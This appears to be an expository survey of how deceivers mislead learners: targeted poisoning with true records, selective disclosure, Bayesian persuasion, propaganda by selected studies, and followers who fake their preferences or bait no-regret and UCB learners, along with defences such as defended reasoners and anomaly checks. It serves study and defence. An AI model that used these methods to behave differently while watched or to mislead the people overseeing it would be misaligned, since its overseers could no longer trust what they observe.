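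A deceiver who can replace examples and knows which case comes next can use every replacement on that case. Suppose a buyer has 1,000 test records for hooks. The buyer already knows that one common type, with 800 records, is safe. Twenty rare types have ten records each, and each type is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, independently of the others. The seller may replace 1% of the records. If the next job uses a rare type, G, the seller replaces all ten type G records with true records of the common type, and the buyer can only guess whether type G is safe.

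Each corrupted file hides one type, which accounts for 1% of jobs. But the seller can hide whichever rare type the next job uses, and the rare types together account for 20% of jobs. The buyer will be wrong on half of those jobs, or 10% of all jobs. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that may decline to give a confident answer in such cases.

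The twenty rare types can be safe or unsafe in any combination, so the VC dimension *d* is 20 here. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, when some hypothesis fits perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee under targeted poisoning is proportional to *d*η until it levels off at a constant. Their deceiver may use false labels, but the hook seller causes damage of the same order with only true ones.

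To achieve this error, the learner divides *n* examples into about 7η*n* groups, learns a rule from each group, and takes a majority vote among the rules. With 10,000 examples and η = 1%, that makes 700 groups of about 14. The deceiver can alter 100 examples, so it can affect at most 100 groups. The small size of the groups limits how accurate each rule can be. More data would add groups without making them larger, so it wouldn't reduce the error below this level.

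### When no rule fits perfectly

Blum and colleagues considered only problems in which some hypothesis fits perfectly, because it is otherwise unclear what a correct label means. Suppose half the reels of an old type of cable hold 0.5 tonnes, half break under that load, and the two kinds look the same. Records of "held" and "broke" at that load can both be true. Even with 10,000 such records, a buyer who expects the next reel to behave like the majority will be wrong half the time, and no other way of predicting from those records can do better.

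Now suppose the seller has secretly tested the next reel and may withhold up to 200 of the 10,000 records. The full results usually split almost evenly, so the seller can nearly always give the wrong prediction a majority by withholding records that support the right one. The buyer will be wrong about 98% of the time, although every record in the file is true.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that this kind of attack can work against any deterministic learner, meaning one that always draws the same conclusion from the same data. For any such learner, there is a source on which a deceiver who replaces a small share of a large sample can raise the learner's error to about twice the lowest achievable error, or more.

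A learner can limit the damage by answering partly at random. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows that the best such learner can keep its error within about √(*d*η) of the lowest achievable error, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no learner can guarantee a smaller gap. The square root is easiest to explain with the reels, where *d* is 1. If η is 1%, √η is 10%. To stay within about ten points of the lowest achievable error on honest data, the buyer must nearly always predict "broke" when only 40% of reels hold and nearly always predict "held" when 60% do.

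Between these two points, the buyer's probability of predicting "held" has to rise from almost zero to almost one. On average it rises by about five percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of reels that hold. A seller who can shift that share by one percentage point in either direction can therefore always find a share at which the shift changes the buyer's predictions by an amount on the order of √η.

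The learner that achieves the bound chooses a hypothesis at random, and the probability of choosing a given hypothesis falls exponentially as it disagrees with more of the sample. A modified version has the same guarantee even if the deceiver sees the learner's random choices before altering the data. The deceiver can't adapt the source of the examples to those choices, because the source is fixed before the learner makes them.

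## A learner who knows the evidence may have been selected

The worst-case theorems on true examples concern learners who follow a fixed method and ignore how their records were chosen. A Bayesian learner, who assigns a probability to each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule, can also treat the seller's choice of records as evidence.

### Five successes out of ten

Suppose the reels of a new cable all look alike. The buyer knows that either 70% or 50% of them hold 0.5 tonnes, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. The seller tests ten reels and shows the buyer five results, all of them "held".

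A naive buyer treats these as five random tests. The chance of five holds in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, for the better cable and 0.5⁵, or about 3%, for the worse one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is the better cable is now

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.5⁵) ≈ 84%.

A better-informed buyer knows that the seller ran ten tests, that the order form has room for only five results, and that the seller reports five successes whenever there are enough. From a form showing five successes, this buyer can conclude only that at least five of the ten reels held. The chance of that is 95% for the better cable and 62% for the worse one, so the buyer's belief in the better cable rises only from 50% to 60%. If the seller had run twenty tests, it would hardly rise, because even the worse cable would produce at least five successes more than 99% of the time.

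Now suppose the form had room for all ten results, and the buyer is sure the seller would have shown every success. The five missing tests must then be failures. Five successes out of ten are more typical of the worse cable, so the buyer's belief that the cable is the better one falls to 29%.

All these buyers apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same five true records. They reach 84%, 60% and 29% because they make different assumptions about how the seller chose the records.

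### Why silence can be bad news

Economists study this situation in *disclosure games*, in which an informed party may withhold facts but not falsify them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a seller who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer orders more. The seller's report may be as vague as the seller likes, but it must be true. Milgrom proved that if the buyer understands the seller's motives and can tell when something is missing, the seller discloses everything relevant to the purchase. He credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

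For example, suppose the cable's seller must show either all ten results or none. A buyer who sees all ten will believe the following.

| Reels that held, out of ten | Belief in the better cable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 7 | 69% |
| 6 | 49% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 0 | 0.6% |

If the buyer at first draws no conclusion from silence and keeps a belief of 50%, a seller with seven or more successes gains by showing the results. Only sellers with six or fewer then stay silent, so a buyer who realises this lowers that belief to 30% on seeing no results. Now a seller with six successes also gains by showing them. That lowers the buyer's belief after silence to 19%, which gives a seller with five successes a reason to disclose as well. This continues until only a seller with no successes has nothing to gain from disclosure.

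Milgrom's proof also covers partial reports. The seller could always disclose everything, so any report the seller chooses must leave the buyer's estimate of the product at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who knows the seller's strategy makes estimates that are right on average, so over all the data the seller might have, the estimates after the seller's reports must average the same as the estimates after full disclosure. Since they are also never lower, they must be equal in every case.

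### When the seller can hide bad results

The argument fails if the buyer can't tell whether the seller has anything to hide. Sobel (2020) points out in *Lying and Deception in Games* that partial disclosure can then be the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by changing on its own.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance that the seller ran no tests, and a seller who ran none can't prove it. In equilibrium, sellers with six or more successes show their results and sellers with five or fewer keep quiet. A buyer who sees no results puts the probability that the cable is the better one at 41%. A seller with only three successes benefits from keeping quiet, since showing them would lower that probability to 7%.

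A seller may also withhold facts when disclosure is expensive or when the buyer has limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer with the short order form reasons this way and arrives at 60%.

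Real buyers may not be suspicious enough of what sellers leave out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the information they hadn't seen. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous, and their expectations were accurate on average. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers to interpret silence.

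### Can a rational buyer be deceived?

The buyer who settles on a probability of 41% has made no mistake, because the cable is the better one in 41% of all cases in which sellers keep quiet. But a seller who has three successes and keeps quiet about them still leaves this buyer far from the truth.

Sobel counts this as deception. His definition compares the beliefs that a message produces with those that another available message would have produced. Let θ be the truth as the sender knows it, and let μ(· | *m*) be the receiver's beliefs after message *m*. The message *m* is deceptive if the sender could have sent some other message *n*, after which the receiver would have given θ a positive probability, such that

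μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives θ no probability at all. In other words, *m* produces the beliefs that *n* would have produced, diluted with beliefs that rule out the truth.

For the silent seller, θ is "three reels out of ten held". The buyer would have been certain of this if the seller had shown the results, but instead divides belief among "no tests" and every result from zero to five successes. A seller who ran no tests, and can't prove it, doesn't deceive anyone by staying silent, because no other message would have brought the buyer closer to the truth.

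This definition doesn't depend on what the buyer believed before the message. A seller who reveals part of the truth may make the buyer's beliefs more accurate and still deceive, if the seller could have revealed all of it. A lie that the receiver fully expects doesn't deceive. If every seller adds 0.1 tonnes to the advertised breaking point and every buyer subtracts it, the sellers lie but the buyers still form accurate beliefs.

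Deception in this sense can't occur in equilibrium if the receiver ignores every message, but the receiver then loses whatever information the messages carry. It also can't occur if the receiver can always work out the truth from the message, as happens when all the facts come out. It can occur when senders who know different things send the same message. Poker players, for example, may judge the odds of a bluff perfectly but still can't tell which large bets are bluffs.

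Sobel cites Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who use "deception" more narrowly, for false beliefs that conflict with the sender's actual strategy, and therefore hold that it can't occur in a standard equilibrium. On their view, the buyer at 41% is ignorant rather than deceived. An advantage of Sobel's definition is that it suits a learner who assigns probabilities to rules and never settles on one. It also leaves open whether deception does harm, since a doctor who conceals a terminal diagnosis may deceive a patient for the patient's own good.

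### When selection helps the buyer

A buyer who knows how the seller selects results may even learn more from them than from random ones. Suppose each test measures the load at which a reel breaks, and the seller shows only the highest of ten measurements. Each measurement is the cable's typical strength plus some random variation, so a naive buyer will overestimate the cable's strength. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the highest of ten measurements is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. A buyer who knows that the seller picked the highest of ten can subtract this amount.

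After the correction, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the best of ten varies from one batch to the next. If measurements follow a normal distribution, the best of ten has a standard deviation only 0.59 times that of a single random measurement, so the buyer is better off with the seller's pick than with a random one. If they follow an exponential distribution, where very high results are more common, the standard deviation is 1.24 times as large and the buyer is worse off with the seller's pick.

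Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, found the general condition under which selection makes a single reported result more or less informative. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the random part of a measurement is at most *x*. If the logarithm of −log *F* is concave, every extra hidden test makes the best result more informative, and if it is convex, every extra test makes it less informative. It is linear only for the Gumbel distribution, where selection only adds a known amount to the result.

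If test results are normally distributed, the best of an extremely large number of them would reveal the cable's strength almost exactly. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a buyer for whom reading results takes effort can exploit this by promising to look at only one. The seller then has a reason to run many tests in search of an impressive result. If tests are cheap enough, the buyer does better than if the seller disclosed everything, because full disclosure would give the buyer more to read and might lead the seller to run fewer tests.

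The same mathematics applies to a biased medical researcher who secretly gives a new treatment to the healthiest patients and leaves the sickest untreated. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone and patients' health is normally distributed, an evaluator who expects this bias learns more from the researcher's trial than from a randomised one.

These results depend on the exact form of selection. If measurements are normally distributed and the seller discards every one below a fixed threshold, then shows one of the rest at random, the buyer learns less than from an unselected measurement.

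### A test designed to persuade

A seller who must report every result can still influence the buyer by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who designs an experiment in full view of the receiver and can't hide or distort the result. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion in this sense as influencing behaviour by providing information.

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation she acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Each group makes up 30% of all defendants, so half of those incriminated are guilty. That is just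 enough for the judge to convict them all, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

A cable seller could do the same with a light test load. Suppose 30% of cable types are strong, and the buyer accepts any type that is at least as likely to be strong as weak. The seller's best load is one that every strong type and three sevenths of the weak types can hold. The buyer will then accept 60% of types, even though the test results are honest.

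The judge's beliefs are right on average. She thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60% of cases and impossible in the other 40%, which averages to the 30% she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule imposes, so for any spread of beliefs with the right average, some experiment produces it.

The prosecutor can therefore find the best experiment from a graph of the chance of conviction against the judge's belief in guilt. The chance is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 from there upwards. If an experiment leads to one of two beliefs, the overall chance of conviction is the height of the straight line between those two points on the graph, measured at the judge's starting belief of 30%. The line that is highest there runs from a belief of 0, with no conviction, to a belief of 50%, with certain conviction, and its height at 30% is 0.6.

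The investigation doesn't help the judge, who reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, as often as if she had acquitted everyone. But this isn't deception under Sobel's definition, because the prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty when designing the investigation and can't choose what to report afterwards. A seller who already knows that the cable is weak can choose a light load to hide it, and a buyer who suspects this should treat that choice as a clue.

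### Sharing only the favourable studies

Selected evidence can badly mislead an audience that doesn't allow for the selection. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated a strategy that the American tobacco industry adopted in the 1950s. The industry publicised independent research that suited it, and published only the convenient results from research it funded itself.

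In the simulation, scientists compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. They know only that the new treatment is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who favour the new treatment try it a fixed number of times. All the scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their contacts. Policymakers run no tests. They start out doubting the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every study and shows all the policymakers the ones in which the new treatment did badly.

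Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings and examined the runs in which the scientists reached the right answer. The policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist. Although nobody falsified anything, adding the propagandist made the policymakers nearly certain, under many settings, that the old treatment was better, while every scientist was more than 99% sure of the opposite.

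A rough calculation shows how selected studies can mislead a policymaker. Suppose 20 scientists each test the new treatment on ten patients per round, and it works 55% of the time. Successes and failures carry equal weight as evidence, so only the difference between their numbers matters. The average study has one more success than failures, but by chance about 26% of studies have more failures than successes, by three on average. In a typical round, the propagandist can pass on five such studies, with about 16 surplus failures in total. A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists hears only ten surplus successes from them, and so moves towards the wrong answer.

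This policymaker may count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the overall pattern remained.

Larger studies are the best protection. With 100 patients, about 13% of studies point the wrong way. With 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand do, which leaves the propagandist with almost nothing to share. Having more scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if policymakers still listen to the same number of them, the extra studies mainly give the propagandist more material. Long scientific debates can have the same effect.

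A propagandist who funds research and hides the unwelcome results does best by funding the smallest possible studies. A thousand studies of one patient each would yield about 450 failures, and the propagandist could publish only those. A well-meaning journalist can also mislead. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one study from each side in every round, the policymakers took longer to accept the better treatment.

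Weatherall and colleagues call their policymakers rational because they update on all the evidence they receive. But like the naive cable buyer, these policymakers treat selected studies as random ones. A reader who hears only from the propagandist might receive five studies with a total of 16 more failures than successes. Taken at face value, these studies cut the odds that the new treatment is better by a factor of 25.

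A reader who receives five unfavourable studies, and knows that 20 scientists each ran one study and that the propagandist passes on every unfavourable one, can infer that the other 15 had at least as many successes as failures. A study has a 74% chance of such a result if the new treatment is better and a 50% chance if it is worse. The 15 unseen studies therefore more than outweigh the five unfavourable ones, and the odds that the new treatment is better rise by a factor of about 16 overall. The propagandist has supplied evidence against the claim it wanted to promote, but only to a reader who knows how many studies there were.

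### Conclusions that different settings could reverse

Sometimes nobody knows how many other results there might have been. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in machine learning research. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. Researchers usually compare two training methods by trying a range of settings for each and comparing the best results, so their choice of range can determine which method does better.

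Cooper and colleagues trained an image classifier with two common methods, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. SGD performed better when they varied only the learning rate, but the two methods performed about equally well when they also varied a second Adam setting. Significance tests did not guard against this discrepancy, because they assess the results of a search and not the choice of what to search.

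A Bayesian reader would need a probability for every range of settings the researchers might have chosen. Cooper and colleagues see no reasonable way to assign such probabilities, so they instead use modal logic, the logic of what is possible and what is necessary. They imagine a demon, inspired by Descartes, that wants to mislead the reader. The demon may run searches with any settings and delete any records, as long as this takes no more than time *t* on average. It can't control the random numbers the searches use.

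Write ◇ₜ for "the demon can bring it about within time *t* that" and *B* for "the reader concludes that". The reader is safe from deception if, for every claim *p*,

¬(◇ₜ*Bp* ∧ ◇ₜ*B*¬*p*).

This means that the demon can't be able to lead the reader to *p* and also be able to lead the reader to its opposite. Cooper and colleagues show how to turn any naive reader, *B*ₙ, into a *defended reasoner*, *B*\*, that meets this condition:

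*B*\**p* = *B*ₙ*p* ∧ ¬◇ₜ*B*ₙ¬*p*.

The defended reasoner accepts *p* only if the naive reader would accept it and the demon could not have made the naive reader accept "not *p*" within time *t*. The demon therefore can't be able to lead the defended reasoner to either conclusion at will. If it can make the defended reasoner accept "not *p*", it can make the naive reader accept "not *p*" too, so the defended reasoner won't accept *p*.

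A cable buyer who knows that the seller may have selected the test results would conclude nothing from five successes. Even if 70% of the reels hold, a seller who wanted to make the cable look bad could collect five failures in about 17 tests, and a naive buyer shown only those failures would believe the cable is bad.

It may be hard to work out everything a demon could do, so Cooper and colleagues also give a practical version for searches that pick settings at random. The reader asks for one long record of trials, divides it into equal groups, and accepts only the conclusions a naive reader would draw from every group separately. If the rules limit how much the permitted searches can differ, the number of groups needed grows only with the square root of *t*. An honest researcher therefore needs to do only about ten times as much work to guard against a demon with 100 times as much computing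 time.

The defence doesn't guarantee that an accepted conclusion is true, and it often leaves the reader with no conclusion. Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version of it on SGD and Adam, with 200 training runs for each method. They drew 10,000 small random samples of the runs and took a majority verdict from each. About 79% of the verdicts went against the claim that SGD performs better. A reader who required 75% agreement would reject the claim, while one who required 80% would reach no conclusion.

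## Teaching a learner the wrong lesson through repeated play

So far the deceiver has interfered with evidence about something other than itself, such as a cable. A learner may also study the deceiver's own behaviour, and the deceiver can then mislead it by behaving differently while the learner is watching.

### A seller who delivers late on purpose

Suppose a buyer orders cable from the same seller every month. The buyer first decides how to pay, and the seller then delivers on time or late. Each cell of the table lists the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second.

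| | L: seller delivers on time | R: seller delivers late |
|---|---|---|
| A: buyer pays on delivery | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B: buyer pays in advance | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The buyer doesn't know the seller's payoffs, so they try both ways of paying and watch what happens. An honest seller always delivers on time, because late delivery earns them nothing. The buyer gets 3 by paying on delivery and 2 the other way, so they settle on paying on delivery, which leaves the seller with 1 per order.

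A deceptive seller delivers late whenever the buyer pays on delivery. The buyer now gets 1 from paying on delivery and 2 from paying in advance, and so settles on paying in advance. The seller earns 3 per order instead of 1, and the buyer gets 2 instead of 3.

The pretence costs the seller 1 for every trial order with payment on delivery. If the buyer places five such orders, the seller gives up 5 and recovers it within three orders paid in advance.

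The buyer has correctly recorded that those deliveries were late, but wrongly concludes that the seller prefers to deliver late when paid on delivery. If the buyer had kept paying on delivery anyway, the seller would have had no reason to go on losing money.

Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a *leader* (here the buyer) commits to a choice and a *follower* (the seller) replies. In the example, the buyer can commit only to A or to B. In the standard theory, the buyer can also commit to choosing between them at random with set probabilities, and the seller must reply before learning the result. The seller then needs a convincing reply to every such mixture.

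Suppose the seller pretends to like late delivery under A exactly as much as on-time delivery under B. A seller with those preferences would deliver on time as long as the probability of A was at most one half, so the buyer would choose A half the time and get 2.5 on average, while the seller got 2. The seller does better with a stricter rule, which is to deliver on time only if the probability of A is at most 1%. The buyer then chooses A 1% of the time, which gives the buyer 2.01 on average and the seller 2.98.

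### How far a follower can mislead a leader

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can in this way bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its *maximin* payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The buyer's maximin payoff is 1, from always paying on delivery, so the seller can lead the buyer to any outcome worth at least 1 to the buyer.

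The follower answers every unwanted choice with the reply that hurts the leader most. If the replies followed no pattern, the leader might notice that no real preferences could produce them. But Birmpas and colleagues proved that the follower can achieve anything it could with arbitrary replies by acting on an invented table of payoffs, which a computer can find quickly. By giving up an arbitrarily small amount of payoff, the follower can also make the outcome it wants the leader's only best choice, as the seller does with the 1% rule.

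These results consider only the final outcome and leave out what the follower loses by pretending while the leader is learning. They also assume that the leader treats the follower's replies as genuine.

### How a leader can respond

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) considered a leader who expects the follower to be deceptive. The follower belongs to one of several known types and may imitate any other.

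In their main example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher loses 1 if he meets the ranger. When wildlife prices are normal, a successful attack on either area is worth 1 to him. When prices for the wildlife in area 1 are high, a successful attack is worth 3 there and 1/3 in area 2. The ranger considers the two situations equally likely. The ranger gains about 1 by patrolling the area the poacher attacks and loses 1 otherwise.

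Against a high-price poacher, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the ranger an average of 0.5 and the poacher 0. Against a normal-price poacher, the ranger does best by dividing patrols equally, and averages 0. If a high-price poacher behaves as though prices were normal, the ranger therefore divides patrols equally, and the poacher attacks area 1 and earns 1 on average. The ranger's average across both types of poacher falls from 0.25 to 0.

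The ranger can remedy this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time, instead of dividing patrols equally. A normal-price poacher will then attack area 2. A high-price poacher who wants to keep imitating him must also attack area 2, at an expected loss. He does better by behaving honestly, and the ranger's average recovers to almost 0.25.

In general, the leader commits in advance to a menu of strategies, one for each type it might identify. Gan and colleagues proved that the best menu is at least as good for the leader as the best single strategy for all types. The cable buyer's simplest defence is to use a single strategy and announce that they will pay on delivery whatever happens. A seller who was only pretending to prefer late delivery will then deliver on time, while one who really prefers it will still deliver late. The buyer gains from this policy if fewer than half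 of the sellers who deliver late are sincere.

Finding the best menu can be very hard. With *k* types, a simple method guarantees the leader at least 1/*k* of the best achievable payoff. Gan and colleagues proved that no fast method can do substantially better unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes easy if the leader may choose at random among several plans for each type and considers only menus under which every type does best by being honest.

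The follower's deception can even help the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader can safely cooperate, and both end up better off.

### Reputation as deception

A deceiver may also face a series of victims who each see what happened to the earlier ones. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson analysed this situation in 1982, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts did so separately the same year.

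Suppose a cable seller has a monopoly in each of twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. A competitor who opens one gains ½ if the seller tolerates it and loses ½ if the seller starts a price war. An ordinary seller loses more from a price war than from tolerating the shop, but less than they gain from having a town to themselves.

If everyone knows that the seller is ordinary, its threats are useless. The seller has no reason to fight in the last town, because no competitors remain to deter. The competitor in the nineteenth town can work this out, and knows that fighting there wouldn't deter the last competitor either. The same reasoning extends back to the first town, so all twenty competitors open.

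Now suppose the competitors think there is a 1% chance that the seller enjoys price wars and will always fight. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the first fourteen competitors stay away. An ordinary seller would fight an early competitor, because tolerating even one would reveal that it doesn't always fight and bring in all the others. Competitors begin to open only in the last six towns, where an ordinary seller fights some of the time. The first price war there raises the probability competitors assign to a seller who always fights from 1% to about 3%, and each later price war doubles it.

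Sobel's definition of deception covers actions as well as messages. An ordinary seller who starts a price war meets it, because tolerating the shop would have revealed that the seller was ordinary. However, the competitors reason correctly, and their beliefs are right on average.

### A buyer who knows only averages

The economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel proposed a theory in 2010 in which the victim does make a mistake. The victim knows how each type of opponent behaves on average but not how that behaviour changes with the situation. The table below adapts their example, as described by Sobel, to the sale of cable. The numbers are the seller's gains, which equal the buyer's losses.

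| | Buyer inspects the reel | Buyer trusts the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends a good reel | 5 | 3 |
| Seller sends a faulty reel | 0 | 7 |

The buyer does better by trusting the seller only if the chance of a good reel is above 7/9, or about 78%.

Each seller makes two deliveries. Half the sellers are simple and send a good reel both times. The other half are shrewd and send a good reel first and a faulty one second. The buyer knows that simple sellers always send good reels and that shrewd ones do so half the time, but has never looked at first and second deliveries separately.

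The buyer inspects the first reel and finds that it is good. Using the averages, the buyer calculates that the seller is simple with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

The buyer then estimates the chance that the next reel is good as 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, or about 83%, and trusts the seller. But both types of seller begin with a good reel, so the first delivery was no evidence of which type this one is. The real chance is 50%, and the buyer should have inspected again.

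A shrewd seller earns 5 from the first delivery and 7 from the second, 12 in total. If the buyer understood the pattern, the seller could expect only about 7.8 from the two deliveries.

The buyer goes wrong because their set of hypotheses doesn't include "good first, faulty second". Their averages are accurate, and Bayes' rule is the right way to combine them. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because the averages would stay the same.

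### Exploiting a learner with no regret

Many learning programs keep a running total of what each possible choice would have earned and favour the choices with the best totals, without modelling their opponent. Such a program has *no regret* if, over a long game, its average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an opponent, the "optimizer", can gain from a no-regret learner. The natural benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimizer could earn per round if it openly committed to a strategy and the learner played its best reply. Under mild conditions, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner.

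The optimizer can do much better against some learners. In a simplified version of their example, the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The optimizer's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives the optimizer more than 0 on average.

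Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always makes the choice with the best total so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds, and the learner plays Left. After those rounds, Left has a total of 5, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Within about five rounds, the total for Left falls below zero and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but it gains 1 per round and needs all 500 rounds of Bottom to make up its deficit. So the learner stays with Right almost to the end, and the optimizer earns about 990, an average of nearly 1 per round.

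The learner ends with no regret, because its total is about 0 and no fixed choice would have earned more. The guarantee compares the learner only with fixed choices over the whole game, and the optimizer used the first half to make Middle look bad by that measure.

Deng and colleagues proved that this kind of exploitation works against every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely makes a choice whose total payoff so far is well behind the best. Several popular methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which is also a standard way to combine many predictors. The optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two choices, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

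A learner can also protect itself by meeting a stricter standard, *no swap regret*. This means it could not have gained much by replacing every use of any one choice with another. The learner in the example fails this test, because playing Middle every time it chose Right would have earned it almost 500 more. Any no-regret method can be converted into one with no swap regret, and the optimizer then gets at most the Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that becomes negligible in a long game.

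*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) extended this analysis to learners with private information about their own payoffs, and defined another standard, polytope swap regret. But *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) points out that ordinary no-regret learners remain common. It cites a 2018 result that a seller in repeated auctions can take the entire value of the trade from a mean-based buyer, which is more than the seller could get from a strategic buyer.

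An optimizer may have trouble finding the best plan. Deng and colleagues reduced the problem to steering the learner's running totals along the most profitable path, but left open how to compute that path. The Stackelberg strategy is best against learners with no swap regret but may not be against others, so *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that receives advice about which algorithm the learner uses.

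### Baiting an optimistic learner

Some learners see only the reward for the choice they actually make, so they must also try options they know little about. A standard method, *upper confidence bound* (UCB), gives each option a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus,

*c* √(ln *t* / *N*),

where *t* is the number of the current round, *N* is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. The learner picks the option with the highest score.

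Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, analysed a leader who deceives a follower of this kind. In a "honeypot" phase, the leader plays so that one option gives the follower high rewards. In the "trap" phase, the leader switches to a strategy that benefits the leader and harms the follower when the follower chooses that option. The leader never falsifies a reward and only makes moves that the game allows.

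For example, suppose the option gives a reward of 1 in each of 100 rounds and only 0.2 per round after that, while the follower's average for the alternatives is 0.5. Ignoring the bonuses, the follower stays with the option for another 167 rounds, until its average falls below 0.5. The leader benefits from the deception if its total gain over those 167 rounds exceeds what it lost by setting up the honeypot.

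The bonus works against the leader, however. With the usual value of *c* (√2), by round 100 an option that the follower has tried only once has a bonus of about 3.0, while one it has tried 98 times has a bonus of 0.3. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no honeypot can outweigh this difference, and the follower will soon try the alternatives again. The trap therefore works only if the bonus is smaller or the follower already has more experience of the alternatives.

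In simulations by Kocabay and colleagues, the deceptive leader earned less on average than one playing the Stackelberg strategy in randomly generated games, and slightly more in games about guarding targets. In a game built to meet the conditions of their theorem, it gained about 55,000 over 200,000 rounds, provided it returned to the Stackelberg strategy once the follower had escaped. When the follower also tested for sudden changes in its rewards, it escaped after three rounds, and the leader earned about 527 less than it would have without the deception.

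### Watching for behaviour that doesn't fit

A victim may thus notice that something is wrong without understanding the deception. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, built this idea into a model called ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that plans while uncertain about other agents and their beliefs. In such models, an agent can't correctly model an opponent that reasons about others more deeply than it does.

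The main test was a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver some share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes the sender is one of two kinds. The first makes offers at random. The second wants to keep at least some minimum share and will raise a low offer after a refusal. Refusing is worthwhile only against the second kind.

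A sender that reasons one level deeper can exploit this by pretending to be random. It opens with a high offer, which a sender trying to keep a minimum share would be very unlikely to make, and then makes low offers. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts the low ones. Bayes' rule doesn't correct the mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of twelve offers. In the simulations, deceptive senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

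The ℵ-mechanism adds two checks for each type of opponent that the receiver knows about:

- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver checks whether the opponent's actions occur about as often as they should for that type. If the type's actions depend on what happened earlier, the receiver simulates many games and compares how far a file-compression program can shrink the real and simulated sequences. Too much repetition makes a sequence shrink more than it should.
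- **Reward.** The receiver checks whether its total reward so far falls within the range that simulations predict for that type.

The second check detects what Bayes' rule misses. Twelve random offers should add up to about 6. Twelve offers of 0.2 add up to 2.4, more than three standard deviations below that, even though this exact sequence is as likely as any other sequence of random offers.

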